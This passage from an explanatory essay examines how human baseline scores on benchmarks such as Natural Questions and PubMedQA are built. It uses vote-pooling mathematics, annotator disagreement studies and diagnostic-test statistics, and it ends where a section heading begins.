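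The super-annotator's own cutoff is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Some extra caution makes sense because real annotators don't all choose the same passage, so even the most popular answer may fail to match the key. But the cutoff also keeps the super-annotator from getting the best possible score. In the example with p = 0.4, it declines about 42% of the time because, by chance, fewer than 8 of the 20 annotators gave an answer. Its accuracy is 52.7%, against 66.3% for always answering. Google describes the scores of 87% and 76% on the dataset's page as a "human upper bound", but a system with better estimates of how people respond could score higher.

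Wording works in the same way. Suppose the key for the blood question consists of five of the 25 annotators, and apply the rule to someone among the other 20:

| Short answer | People who gave it | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| to the lungs | 6 | 73% |
| the lungs | 4 | 52% |
| lungs | 4 | 52% |
| A more precise phrase that nobody else used | up to 6 | 0% |
| No answer | 5 | almost 0% |

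If the six precise phrases all differ, the 25 people score about 34% on average. Someone who knew that "to the lungs" was the most common answer could score more than twice that. The person who named the valve and the arteries would score zero, despite arguably knowing the most about the heart.

### How much of the gain is from correcting errors?

Pooling annotators can raise the score by correcting errors or by predicting the consensus, but only correcting errors makes the answers better. Which of these happens depends on why annotators disagree. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) distinguish tasks with an objective truth, such as whether a scan shows a tumor, from tasks like rating jokes. They treat disagreement as noise in the first kind of task, but as real differences in judgment in the second, where people can disagree without anyone being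 wrong. They add that some tasks can be seen either way.

Error explains only some of the disagreement between annotators on Natural Questions. *TyDi QA* (2020), a similar benchmark in 11 languages, contains a clear example of error. Asked when the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi won his first title, two annotators correctly chose 1997 and the third chose 2001, a date that stood out in a long list of years. A majority vote corrects this kind of mistake. Annotators also miss answers. Experts who checked 200 of the benchmark's question-answer pairs in Finnish and Russian found that 15% of the "no answer" responses were wrong, always because the annotator had overlooked an answer on the page. With several annotators, at least one is likely to find it.

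The Natural Questions figures also allow a rough estimate of how much is not error. The experts accepted 90% of individual annotators' long answers, but the scoring rule accepted only 80.4%. For short answers the figures are 84% and 63.4%. Of the 19.6% of long answers that counted as wrong, then, at most about 10 points can be answers that the experts would have rejected. The remainder, around half, were good enough for the experts and simply failed to match the key. For short answers the share is at least 56%. (The experts and the scoring rule didn't judge exactly the same annotations, so these shares are approximate.)

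The opposite also happens. In the Dorothy question from the table above, the passage says that a witch tells Dorothy to ask the wizard for help, and the experts graded it as wrong. Six of the 25 annotators chose it anyway, and three others gave some other answer. If five of the 25 form the key at random, a system that gives this wrong passage has a 58% chance of being right under the rule. (The super-annotator gets this question wrong however the 25 are split. If the key contains two or more of the nine answers, at most seven are left among the other 20, so it declines when it should answer. If the key contains one or none, at least eight are left, so it answers when it should decline.)

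*TyDi QA* describes a choice between "a fair contest", in which any correct answer counts, and "a game with preferred answers", in which the best strategy is to give the answer most people prefer. It gives the super-annotator as an example of such a game and puts the super-annotator's gain at around 15 points of F1.

The experts graded only the answers that annotators gave, so their grades don't measure recall. Nobody checked how many of the "no answer" responses in the 25-way study were oversights like those in *TyDi QA* and how many were reasonable judgments about debatable answers. The team also didn't report expert grades for the super-annotator's answers, which would have shown directly whether those answers were better or only more typical.

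### Why a model can learn the same trick

Each of the 307,373 training questions in Natural Questions has only one annotation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues stress that a model trained on these annotations can still outperform a single annotator.

A model is trained on one response to each question, but on many similar questions. If 40% of annotators answer questions of a certain kind, a well-trained model will estimate the probability of an answer at about 40%. Because this is above the threshold of 0.314, the model can answer every time. In the example above, that gives it 66.3% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for the annotators it learned from. In effect, the model pools annotators across questions, just as the super-annotator pools them on one question.

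Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. In their setting, a model that reproduces the mix of responses in its training data can't beat the best person who contributed to it. A model that always gives the most probable response works like a vote among the contributors, and it can. They tested this with chess. Models trained on games by players rated no higher than 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of around 1,500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. (A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them.)

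A single annotator can be outscored even when all the annotators have the same tendencies. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two such annotators, who labeled items as 0 or 1 partly at random. They trained a model on 1,000 items with one label each. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.58, while the model agreed with them at 0.67. The model scored higher because it always gave the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one.

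In a third simulation, the model did learn more facts than any one of its sources knew. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a world of fictional facts with 100 simulated experts. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model that learned from all of them got over 80% of the facts right. This worked because experts who knew a fact agreed on it, while the others' errors were scattered. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, and then the most common answer can be wrong. A shared misconception lowers the score less on Natural Questions, because the people who wrote the answer key are likely to share it too.

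The first single model to outscore one annotator on both tasks came in November 2019. *RikiNet* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2020) reports an F1 of 74.3 for long answers and 57.9 for short ones, against 73.4 and 57.5 for the annotator. The margins are tiny, and the human scores come from the small 25-way sample while the model's come from the full test set of 7,842 questions. On long answers, the model's precision was 74.2%, about 6 points below the annotator's, and its recall was 74.4%, about 7 points above. When it answered, it was wrong more often than the annotator, but it made up for this by finding more of the answers that the scoring rule counts. The team had used the benchmark's scoring script to set the thresholds at which the model would answer.

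In May 2020, the leading system still trailed the super-annotator by 10 F1 points on long answers and nearly 12 on short ones. *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer* (Wang, Shou and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which scored 77.2 and 64.1 respectively.

### How far does this carry over to PubMedQA?

*PubMedQA* relies on the Natural Questions result to claim that a single annotator's score is a lower bound, but the benchmarks differ in most of the features that produced the gain from pooling annotators.

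| | Natural Questions | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Possible responses | Any passage or phrase on the page, or no answer | Yes, no or maybe |
| Answer key | Five annotations, any of which can supply the right answer | One label |
| Who made the key | Five people from the annotator pool | The same two people whose scores the benchmark reports |

*PubMedQA* has no "no answer" option, because its team removed unsuitable questions before labeling began. It therefore avoids the largest source of disagreement about debatable items on Natural Questions, as well as the scoring rule that penalizes people for declining to answer. Annotators also cannot lose points over differences in wording, such as writing "lungs" when others wrote "to the lungs".

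The remaining choice, between "maybe" and the other two labels, is also partly a matter of judgment. The invented conclusion from earlier was "The drug may be useful in selected patients". Suppose 60% of annotators would label it "maybe" and 40% "yes", and neither label is a mistake. Two of them produce the key, and when they disagree, they discuss it and are equally likely to settle on either label. The key is then "maybe" 60% of the time.

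An ensemble of new annotators would choose "maybe" and be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for one new annotator. Predicting the consensus raises accuracy by 8 points here, compared with 33 points on Natural Questions when annotators split 60 to 40. The gain is smaller because a label from two people is much harder to predict than whether at least two of five people gave an answer.

*PubMedQA* reports scores for annotators who also made the answer key. Under the same assumptions, one of them would agree with the other 52% of the time and win half of the remaining discussions, and so would match the key 76% of the time. On questions like this one, a new ensemble that predicted the consensus perfectly would score 16 points lower than that single annotator.

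A group's habits could also differ systematically from those of the people behind the answer key. On Natural Questions, those people come from the same pool as the super-annotator, so their habits match on average. The *PubMedQA* key, however, reflects the habits of two medical students. If the students were readier to choose "maybe" than most people, a larger group would disagree with the key more consistently, and adding members wouldn't help.

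The size of the gain can't carry over either. The annotator who could see the conclusion scored 90.4%, which leaves fewer than 10 points to gain, and by the earlier estimate about three quarters of that person's errors involved "maybe". Pooling would probably help more when the conclusion is hidden. More than half of the 110 errors in that setting were probably confusions of "yes" and "no", and many of those must be misreadings of what a study found. Other readers could outvote a misreading unless they misread the abstract in the same way.

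## How much can voting add, and when does it fail?

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when a group that votes is more likely to be right than any one of its members. His result, the jury theorem, covers choices between two options, one of which is correct. It rests on two assumptions, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out:

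- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- Independence: knowing whether one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is.

If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, it is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

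Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k. Take three people who are each right 78% of the time. All three are right on 47.5% of questions and exactly two are right on 40.2%, so the majority is right on 87.6%. With five people it is right on 92.6%. (Two people gain nothing on yes/no questions. They split 34.3% of the time, and settling those ties by coin toss brings them back to exactly 78%.)

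The 78% comes from the *PubMedQA* annotator who couldn't see the conclusion. Because that benchmark has three labels, these figures illustrate voting and don't predict an ensemble's score on it.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* points out that Condorcet's competence assumption also requires each juror to be as likely to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one. Annotators often break this assumption by favoring one answer. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions on a test and "no" for the rest, and each annotator gets 95% of the "yes" questions right but only 40% of the "no" questions. One annotator averages 67.5%, but a majority vote of a very large group gets every "yes" question right and every "no" question wrong, and scores 50%.

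### Questions that mislead most people

People who average 78% can be more accurate on some questions than on others. They might be right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest, or 90% on three quarters and 42% on the rest. One person averages 78% in both cases, but voting has very different effects in the two cases.

| Voters | 78% on every question | 90% on four fifths, 30% on the rest | 90% on three quarters, 42% on the rest |
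|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 92.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| 7 | 95.4% | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| 9 | 97.1% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% | 75% |

Voting favors the answer most people would give. On easy questions, where each person is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time with three voters and 99.1% with five, and two more voters add only about half a point. On misleading questions, where each person is right 30% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 21.6% with three voters and 16.3% with five, and two more voters lower it by almost four more points.

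A very large group gets all the easy questions right and all the misleading ones wrong, so its score is the share of questions on which most people are right. That share is 80% in one case and 75% in the other. The 75% is below the single person's 78% because one person gets 42% of the misleading questions right and the group gets none. However, the majority scores higher than a single person until the group has more than 50 members.

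Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading questions. It requires that questions people get right 70% of the time be at least as common as questions they get right 30% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of percentages equally far above and below 50%. The majority's accuracy then rises with group size, but only up to the share of questions that people usually get right (plus half of any on which they are exactly 50/50). For example, suppose people are right 90% of the time on 70% of questions, 70% of the time on another 15%, and 30% of the time on the last 15%. One person again averages 78%. Three voters reach 83.0%, five reach 84.4%, and larger groups approach 85%.

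Neither uneven case in the table meets that condition, because each has questions on which people do badly and none on which they do moderately well to balance them. Their scores therefore rise and then fall. A published single-annotator score of 78% could come from any of these situations.

### Why people who never talk make the same mistakes

Annotators usually work alone, but their errors can still be correlated. In the case with 90% and 30%, learning that one person got a question wrong raises the chance that a second person did too from 22% to 48%, because the first person's mistake is evidence that the question is one of the misleading ones.

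The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "common causes" for influences that voters share, and lists several kinds. Voters share evidence, such as the same witness reports, as well as concepts and methods. They can also share circumstances unrelated to the task, such as a noisy or overheated room. All the annotators of a medical benchmark may read the same badly worded abstract, apply the same unclear instruction about when to answer "maybe", and have learned the same rule of thumb about p-values at medical school.

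One can restore independence by considering one question at a time, with its wording and evidence held fixed, so that each person's answer depends only on that person. But competence then becomes hard to defend, since there are some questions that most people will get wrong. The entry describes this as a fundamental tension, because the original theorem needs both conditions at once, while independence is plausible question by question and competence is plausible on average.

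The overall correlation between people's errors doesn't determine the limit on voting accuracy, either. The correlation is 0.34 in the case with 90% and 30%, and 0.25 in the case with 90% and 42%. The second case has the lower correlation but also the lower limit, 75% against 80%, because it has a larger share of questions that most people get wrong. A very large group's vote will be wrong on such a question whether 30% or 42% of people answer it correctly.

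Voting can fail because the text doesn't contain enough information to support the right answer. More annotators reading the same abstract add interpretations of it, but no new evidence. Suppose an abstract with its conclusion removed leaves out the one result that led the researchers to answer "no". Careful readers might all answer "yes", and asking a hundred more of them would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

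### More labels and unequal voters

With three or more labels, the usual rule is plurality, under which the label with the most votes wins even if it has less than half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's result to this rule in 2001. In their version, each person only has to be more likely to vote for the right label than for any single wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time.

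The result then depends largely on how the mistakes are divided among the wrong labels. Suppose the right label is "no" and 45% of people choose it. If 30% choose "yes" and 25% choose "maybe", a large group will answer "no". If 50% choose "yes" and 5% choose "maybe", it will answer "yes". Individual accuracy is 45% in both cases, but the large group is right only in the first.

Voting also helps small groups more when their mistakes are spread across different wrong labels. If people are right 78% of the time and their errors divide evenly between two wrong labels, three voters reach 89.5% accuracy and five reach 95.0%, with ties broken at random, compared with 87.6% and 92.6% for yes/no questions. On *PubMedQA*, voting would help with careless slips but would do little when most readers take a conclusion as "yes" and the answer key has "maybe".

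Voting can also fail when some voters are much better than others. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, on yes/no questions with independent errors. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which beats either weaker voter but is almost 11 points worse than the strongest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. Each extra voter helps cancel out individual errors, but a weak one also lowers the average competence, so adding one can make the majority more or less accurate.

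Weighted votes can fix this if the accuracies are known. Someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so their "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by nine. A "no" from someone who is right 60% of the time divides the odds by 1.5. The best rule multiplies these factors, which is the same as giving each voter a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)) and adding up the weights on each side. Two 60% voters can't overrule the 90% voter, because their combined factor is only 2.25. It takes six, whose combined factor is about 11.4.

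With these weights, the group of three is 90% accurate, the same as its best member, because the other two never change the outcome. Setting the weights requires measuring each person's accuracy on questions with known answers, and errors in those measurements can let a less accurate person decide the outcome. Weighting by average accuracy also doesn't help when the same misleading sentence fools all three voters, because any set of positive weights then gives the wrong answer.

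### Measuring a group against another group

To find out how quickly real groups improve, one needs many answers to each question. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, had crowdworkers judge whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages contained personal attacks. They took 8,000 comments and collected 20 judgments on each. Their method, which they call annotator ensemble baselining, has four steps:

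1. For each comment, randomly choose ten judgments to act as the "truth group". Together these supply the answer key.
2. From the remaining ten, choose between one and ten judgments to act as the "prediction group", and average them.
3. Score the prediction group against the truth group, and score a model against the same truth group.
4. Repeat the whole process 25 times and average the results, since the random split affects the scores.

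They used two measures, AUC and Spearman correlation, both multiplied by 100 here. AUC is the chance that the prediction group gives a higher score to a comment the truth group considers an attack than to one it doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Spearman correlation measures how closely the prediction group's ranking of the comments matches their ranking by the share of the truth group that saw an attack.

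| Prediction group | AUC | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 annotator | 88.5 | 53.6 |
| 3 annotators | 95.5 | 64.8 |
| 5 annotators | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| 7 annotators | 97.8 | 69.9 |
| 10 annotators | 98.5 | 71.1 |
| The model | 97.2 | 66.0 |

The second and third annotators together add 7 points of AUC, the fourth and fifth add 1.6, and the last five add 1.4. Wulczyn and colleagues conclude that their model is as good as a group of three annotators, which it beats on both AUC and Spearman correlation. It roughly ties with five annotators on AUC but trails them on Spearman correlation.

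Some of the early gain comes from the measures themselves. One annotator can only say "attack" or "not an attack", which leaves many pairs of comments tied, while ten annotators can produce 11 different scores. A single person who rated each comment from 0 to 10 might therefore have scored above 88.5 without being any better at recognizing attacks.

The truth group also comes from the same crowd as the prediction group, so mistakes that most of the crowd share count as correct answers, as with the super-annotator on Natural Questions. This helps the scores climb toward 100. Wulczyn and colleagues warn that the crowd's idea of a personal attack may differ from the Wikipedia community's. If experienced Wikipedia editors wrote the answer key, the curve would probably level off sooner and at a lower score.

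### When the group shares a bias

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a task that makes shared bias visible. They used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of a group, such as women in the United States, for whether they personally found it toxic. Other people, who hadn't seen those ratings, estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. The researchers then compared the average of one to ten of these estimates with the actual percentage.

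The averages improved quickly over the first few people and soon leveled off. Amin and colleagues explain this with a formula for the mean squared error of k averaged estimates:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here μ is the bias everyone shares, V is how much individual estimates vary around it, and γ is the correlation between different people's remaining errors. Only the last term shrinks as more people join.

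For example, suppose people's estimates are 10 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.2 between people. Then μ² is 100, γV is 80, and the last term is 320/k. The typical error (the square root of the total) is 22.4 points for one person, 16.9 for three, 15.6 for five and 14.6 for ten. With unlimited people it would still be 13.4. Most of the possible improvement comes from adding the second and third person.

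The researchers infer the correlation from the curve's shape, which fits their formula. But a shared bias alone can also flatten a curve, and people in the study tended to guess too low.

The formula for estimating a group's opinion doesn't carry over directly to voting on a question that has a right answer. A shared bias always makes an average less accurate, but a large group's vote will almost always be right as long as most people still choose the right answer, even if only 60% do. If the bias pushes that share below half, the vote will almost always be wrong.

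### Pooled diagnoses

The largest body of evidence on pooling expert answers comes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors post teaching cases for others to solve. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (2019), Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues used 1,572 of these cases, which 2,069 doctors and medical students had solved independently. For each case, they picked ten responses at random, used one as the individual's answer and formed groups of two to nine from the others.

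Users could submit a ranked list of possible diagnoses. To combine the lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third, and so on. Suppose one doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, a second lists heart failure and then the clot, and a third lists only the clot. The clot gets 2 points and the other two diagnoses get 1 each, so the clot comes first even though only one doctor ranked it first. A list counted as correct if one of its top three entries matched the case author's answer.

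Individuals were right 62.5% of the time. Groups of two scored 12.5 points higher, groups of five 17.8 points higher, and groups of nine 23 points higher, at 85.6%. Groups of nine doctors from other specialties scored 85.5%, while specialists in the relevant field scored 66.3% working alone on the same cases.

Two voters gain nothing on yes/no questions, but pairs of doctors gain here because their answers are ranked lists. A combined top three has room for both doctors' first choices, so a pair gets some of the benefit of an any-correct score. Under the strictest rule, where each person and the group give only one diagnosis, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points. This makes sense because there are thousands of possible diagnoses, and doctors who are wrong are often wrong in different ways.

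Giving much less weight to lower-ranked diagnoses (1/4 for second place, 1/9 for third) left the score for groups of nine almost unchanged, at 85.8%. But when the group could give only one answer, weighting all ranks equally lowered its score to 62.3%, from 70.3% with the standard weights.

*Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in this method. The 2019 team matched different wordings of the correct diagnosis by hand but didn't do the same for wrong ones. If three doctors described the same wrong diagnosis in three ways, the team counted their votes separately, but it added together votes for the right diagnosis. This favors the right answer and requires knowing it in advance.

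Kurvers and colleagues reanalyzed the same cases with software that matched every diagnosis, right or wrong, to a standard medical vocabulary. On the 1,333 cases whose correct answer the software could match, one person scored 46% and ten people scored 76%, again counting the top three diagnoses. The gain was 30 points, even larger than before the correction. Part of the increase may come from the software, which discarded the 13% of diagnoses whose wording it couldn't match exactly. One person can lose a correct answer this way, but in a group of ten, someone else has probably worded it in a way the software recognizes.

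In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) later studied 2,133 cases from the platform. The correct diagnosis was missing from 49% of individual physicians' lists and from 22% of the combined top-five lists of five physicians. If physicians' misses were independent, all five would miss the diagnosis only 2.8% of the time. Some of the difference arises because a diagnosis that only one physician gave can fall outside the combined top five. The rest probably comes from cases that many physicians get wrong.

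Zöller and colleagues also added language models to the groups. Even the weakest of the five models, which did worse than the average physician, usually improved a group slightly. Models and physicians tended to make different mistakes, but the models agreed much more with one another, especially when they were wrong. A group of several models may therefore have fewer independent opinions than members.

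Results on teaching cases probably overstate how much voting helps. The platform's editors choose cases that have a clear answer and something to teach, and users can flag confusing ones for removal, which should eliminate some of the questions that a majority gets wrong. Zöller and colleagues think their gains are likely an upper bound on what pooling would achieve in practice.

One study used real cases and had mixed results. In *Comparison of Diagnostic Recommendations from Individual Physicians versus the Collective Intelligence*, Khoong, Nouri and colleagues (2022) took 35 requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists and posted them on the same platform. A median of seven physicians suggested next steps for each request, such as which tests to order. The answer key consisted of steps that two specialists had independently recommended.

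| Standard | Individual physicians | Pooled list |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the specialists' steps ranks reasonably high | 45% | 69% |
| All of the specialists' steps are at the very top | 22% | 20% |

Pooling made it more likely that a list contained something the specialists wanted, but it didn't help put all the right steps first. With 35 cases, the study could easily have missed a modest difference on the strict standard. The platform's software also counted different wordings of the same step, such as "BP measurement" and "blood pressure measurement", as separate suggestions, which splits the vote. Still, the contrast is a reason to check how a pooled score was calculated, because allowing several answers rewards a group for covering more possibilities, and most question-answering benchmarks accept only one.

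### Voting and discussion

In all these studies, people answered separately and a formula combined their answers. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) distinguish this method from group discussion that continues until consensus in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*. The jury theorem's figures apply only when people answer separately, because discussion changes the answers that go into the vote.

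Partial copying can remove most of the benefit of voting. Suppose A, B and C are each right 78% of the time on yes/no questions, but B and C hear A's answer first and each adopt it half the time. Each still scores 78% individually, but their majority vote scores 80.4%, compared with 87.6% when nobody copies, so three quarters of the gain is lost. If B and C always copied A, the vote would score 78%, the same as A alone.

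However, discussion can correct mistakes that a vote would keep. If two annotators overlook a sentence in an abstract, they can outvote a third who saw it, but in a discussion the third can persuade them by pointing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as a way of sharing sources, which makes people's judgments more alike but bases each one on more information. Discussion usually improves judgments, though a confident speaker who is wrong can mislead everyone. For the three people above, discussion would beat a vote if it led them to the right answer more than 87.6% of the time.

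The sociologist Damon Centola tested a network of 40 doctors who considered the same case three times and could read one another's responses. He told TIME that a network of this size brings a steep improvement, but going from 40 to 4,000 doctors would add very little.

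## Is a single annotator's score a true lower bound?

*PubMedQA* reports one score for each of its two medical students, 90.4% and 78.0%, and calls them "the lower bounds of human performance". Whether human performance is at least that high depends on which humans the phrase refers to and on whether the answer key measured the two students fairly.

### The average person, the best person and the group

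If "human performance" means the average person's accuracy, one annotator's score can be too high or too low, and testing only one person doesn't bias the estimate downward. In *PsycheMME*, the five annotators got 260, 259, 254, 253 and 253 of the same 300 questions right, for an average of 255.8. Testing only one of them would have overstated that average in two cases and understated it in three.

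The phrase can also mean the best person's accuracy. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues point out that chess programs had to face the best humans available, as when IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, while language researchers tend to be vague about which humans they mean. If the annotator's score of 78.0% on the 500 test questions is correct, it is a true lower bound on the best possible human score on those questions, because someone has already achieved it. It is also a lower bound on the any-correct score of any group that includes that annotator. But the bound is weak, because the best person might score 79% or 99%.

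The lower bound also holds only for the conditions of the test, since more time or better tools could change what people can do. Benchmarks rarely describe those conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and found that 49 gave a human baseline and only one of those stated a time limit.

The comparison with Natural Questions suggests that *PubMedQA* uses a third meaning, a lower bound on the accuracy of an ensemble. One person's score is such a bound only if voting helps on these questions. Voting can lower accuracy when a question misleads most people or when that person is much better than the rest of the group. An unreliable answer key also limits how much a group can gain. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), if the labels in a key are about 60% certain, the expected accuracy is about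 60% for both people and models.

### How precise is 78.0%?

Even as an estimate of one student's accuracy, 78.0% is imprecise, because a different random sample of 500 questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) = 1.85 percentage points

and the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times that in each direction, or about 74.4% to 81.6%. For the student who saw the conclusions, the interval is about 87.8% to 93.0%.

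These intervals describe how the same student would do on other questions of the same kind. They leave out differences between people, which can't be measured from one person's answers. Estimating how accurate medical students are on average requires a figure for those differences from another source, and the result depends heavily on which figure is used.

In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, seven annotators marked the simple noun phrases in the same 100 sentences. Their F1 scores against an expert key ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The standard deviation was 1.1 points among the five people in *PsycheMME* and 10.4 points among the three cell-biology annotators in *OmniVCBench*.

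| If medical students vary as much as | Standard deviation between people | 95% range for the average student |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 74.4–81.6% |
| The *PsycheMME* annotators | 1.1 points | 73.7–82.3% |
| The noun-phrase annotators | 3.4 points | 70.4–85.6% |
| The *OmniVCBench* annotators | 10.4 points | 57–99% |

The ranges are rough because each is based on three to seven people, and they come from different tasks and, in one case, a different metric. In the last case, you can infer almost nothing about the average from a single score. Adding questions would barely help, because even with unlimited questions the range would be about 58% to 98%.

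### A key that the test takers wrote

The intervals also assume that the answer key is independent of the person being tested. On *PubMedQA*, the two students wrote the key. If they chose the same label, it became the answer, and they discussed the questions on which they disagreed.

The two annotators made 48 and 110 errors on the 500-question test set, which implies that they disagreed on 158 questions, or on as few as 110 if some discussions ended on a label neither had chosen. They therefore agreed on 342 to 390 questions, or 68.4% to 78.0%.

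Suppose every discussion ended on one of the two students' labels. Both students were then right on each of the 342 questions where they agreed, and one of them was right on each of the 158 where they disagreed. Together they had 2 × 342 + 158 = 842 right answers, an average of 84.2%. That total depends only on how often they agreed, not on what the papers found or how the discussions went. The discussions only affected how the total was split between the students, which was 452 and 390. If they had settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, each would have scored about 84%.

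Now imagine grading the same answers against the truth, assuming that every question has one right answer. The students can't both be right when they disagree, so 842 is the most they could get between them. Every mistake they shared takes two off the total. With 20 shared mistakes, for instance, their true average would be at most 80.2%. So for the two students together, 84.2% is an *upper* bound on average accuracy. (One of them could still be better than their own score, if the discussions wrongly favored the other. And if some discussions ended on the third label, the students may have been marked wrong when one of them was right, which raises the limit on their average to as much as 89.0%.)

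Medical researchers ran into this problem when evaluating new diagnostic tests. They would compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and recheck only the patients on whom the two disagreed. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* calls this method "discrepant resolution" and advises against using it to estimate accuracy.

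The guidance gives an example with 220 patients. The two tests agree on 211 of them. The other nine are retested with the best available method, which agrees with the new test on eight. The new test now seems to be right for 219 of the 220 patients, or 99.5%. But the example also gives every patient's true condition, and both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on. The new test was therefore right for 212 patients, or 96.4%.

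The FDA notes that rechecking only the cases on which the tests disagree can only raise apparent agreement, and that even settling those cases by coin flip would raise it. It knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from these rechecks alone. Researchers also have to check at least some of the cases on which the tests agree, with a trustworthy method. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, likewise reports that experts usually advise against rechecking only the disagreements because the resulting estimates are biased.

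*PubMedQA* had another problem, because the students themselves settled the disagreements. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses the term "incorporation bias" for cases where the method under evaluation helps to produce the reference it is compared with, and explains that this makes the method look more accurate than it is. A persuasive student could win a discussion while being wrong, and the answer key would then record the mistake as correct.

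It is hard to tell how large this effect is. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, annotators scored about 4 to 7 points higher against a key developed from their own answers than on a test that already had a key, but the questions were different and the annotators had more practice by then.

*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, avoided the problem. Its annotators couldn't see the key, and nobody answered a question they had helped to create. They scored 82.5% on 40 questions. Afterwards they reviewed all 40 using the reference solutions, including the ones they had got right, and confirmed every answer in the key. *PubMedQA* has no such check on answers that matched the key. With only 40 questions, though, the 95% interval for *AGORA*'s score is about 12 points in each direction.

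### Is 1% of the key wrong?

*PubMedQA*'s estimate that shared mistakes could affect as few as 1% of the labels is half the product of the two error rates:

½ × 9.6% × 22% = 1.06%

Across all 1,000 questions, that makes about 11 wrong labels.

Those rates come from the same key, so they leave out shared mistakes. If s is the share of questions with a shared mistake, and every discussion ended on the right answer, then the true error rates are 9.6% + s and 22% + s. Putting those into the formula gives s = ½ × (9.6% + s) × (22% + s), so s = 1.3%. The circularity therefore has little effect on its own.

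The assumption that the students' errors are independent matters much more. Suppose that 10% of the abstracts are misleading. On those, the student with the conclusion is wrong half the time, the student without it is wrong 70% of the time, and whenever both are wrong, they choose the same label. On the other 90%, they err independently, at rates of about 10% and 22%. The published scores would still be 90.4% and 78.0%, but 4.5% of the key would be wrong, about 45 labels instead of 11, and the students' true accuracy would be 85.9% and 73.5%.

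Research on labeling errors gives some reason to expect this kind of clustering. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fitted a statistical model to errors measured against a consensus label and found that they depended partly on the document, because some documents confused many annotators. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labeled examples separately and then discussed their disagreements, much as the medical students did. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from 1 to 0, which the paper takes as a sign that contradictions are easy to miss. If one expert can miss a contradiction, sometimes both will, and they won't find it by discussing only their disagreements.

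### The questions that disappeared

The students also dropped any question they couldn't settle, up to 82 of the 1,082 usable ones. The FDA advises against discarding unclear results and warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will perform in practice.

If 82 questions were dropped, about 41 of them would have come from the test set. Adding those back brings the test set to 541 questions, and the score of the student without the conclusion then depends on how many of the 41 that student would have got right.

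| Right answers on the 41 dropped questions | Accuracy on all 541 |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| Half | 75.9% |
| All | 79.7% |

Leaving out missing results doesn't always make a test look better. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes how excluding patients whose condition nobody verified can make a test look better at detecting a disease but worse at ruling it out. On *PubMedQA*, though, dropping questions fairly clearly raised the 78.0% score. The students disagreed on every dropped question, so at most one of them was right each time. The score would not have risen only if the student without the conclusion was right on at least 32 of the 41 dropped questions and the student who could read the conclusion was wrong on all of those.

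Some of the dropped questions may have no single right answer. The experts in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* also failed to settle a few examples, and the paper suggests that these may reflect real variation in how people label rather than clear mistakes. Leaving such questions out is reasonable for grading models, but the human score then describes only the questions on which two people could agree.

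### When an error is a fair reading

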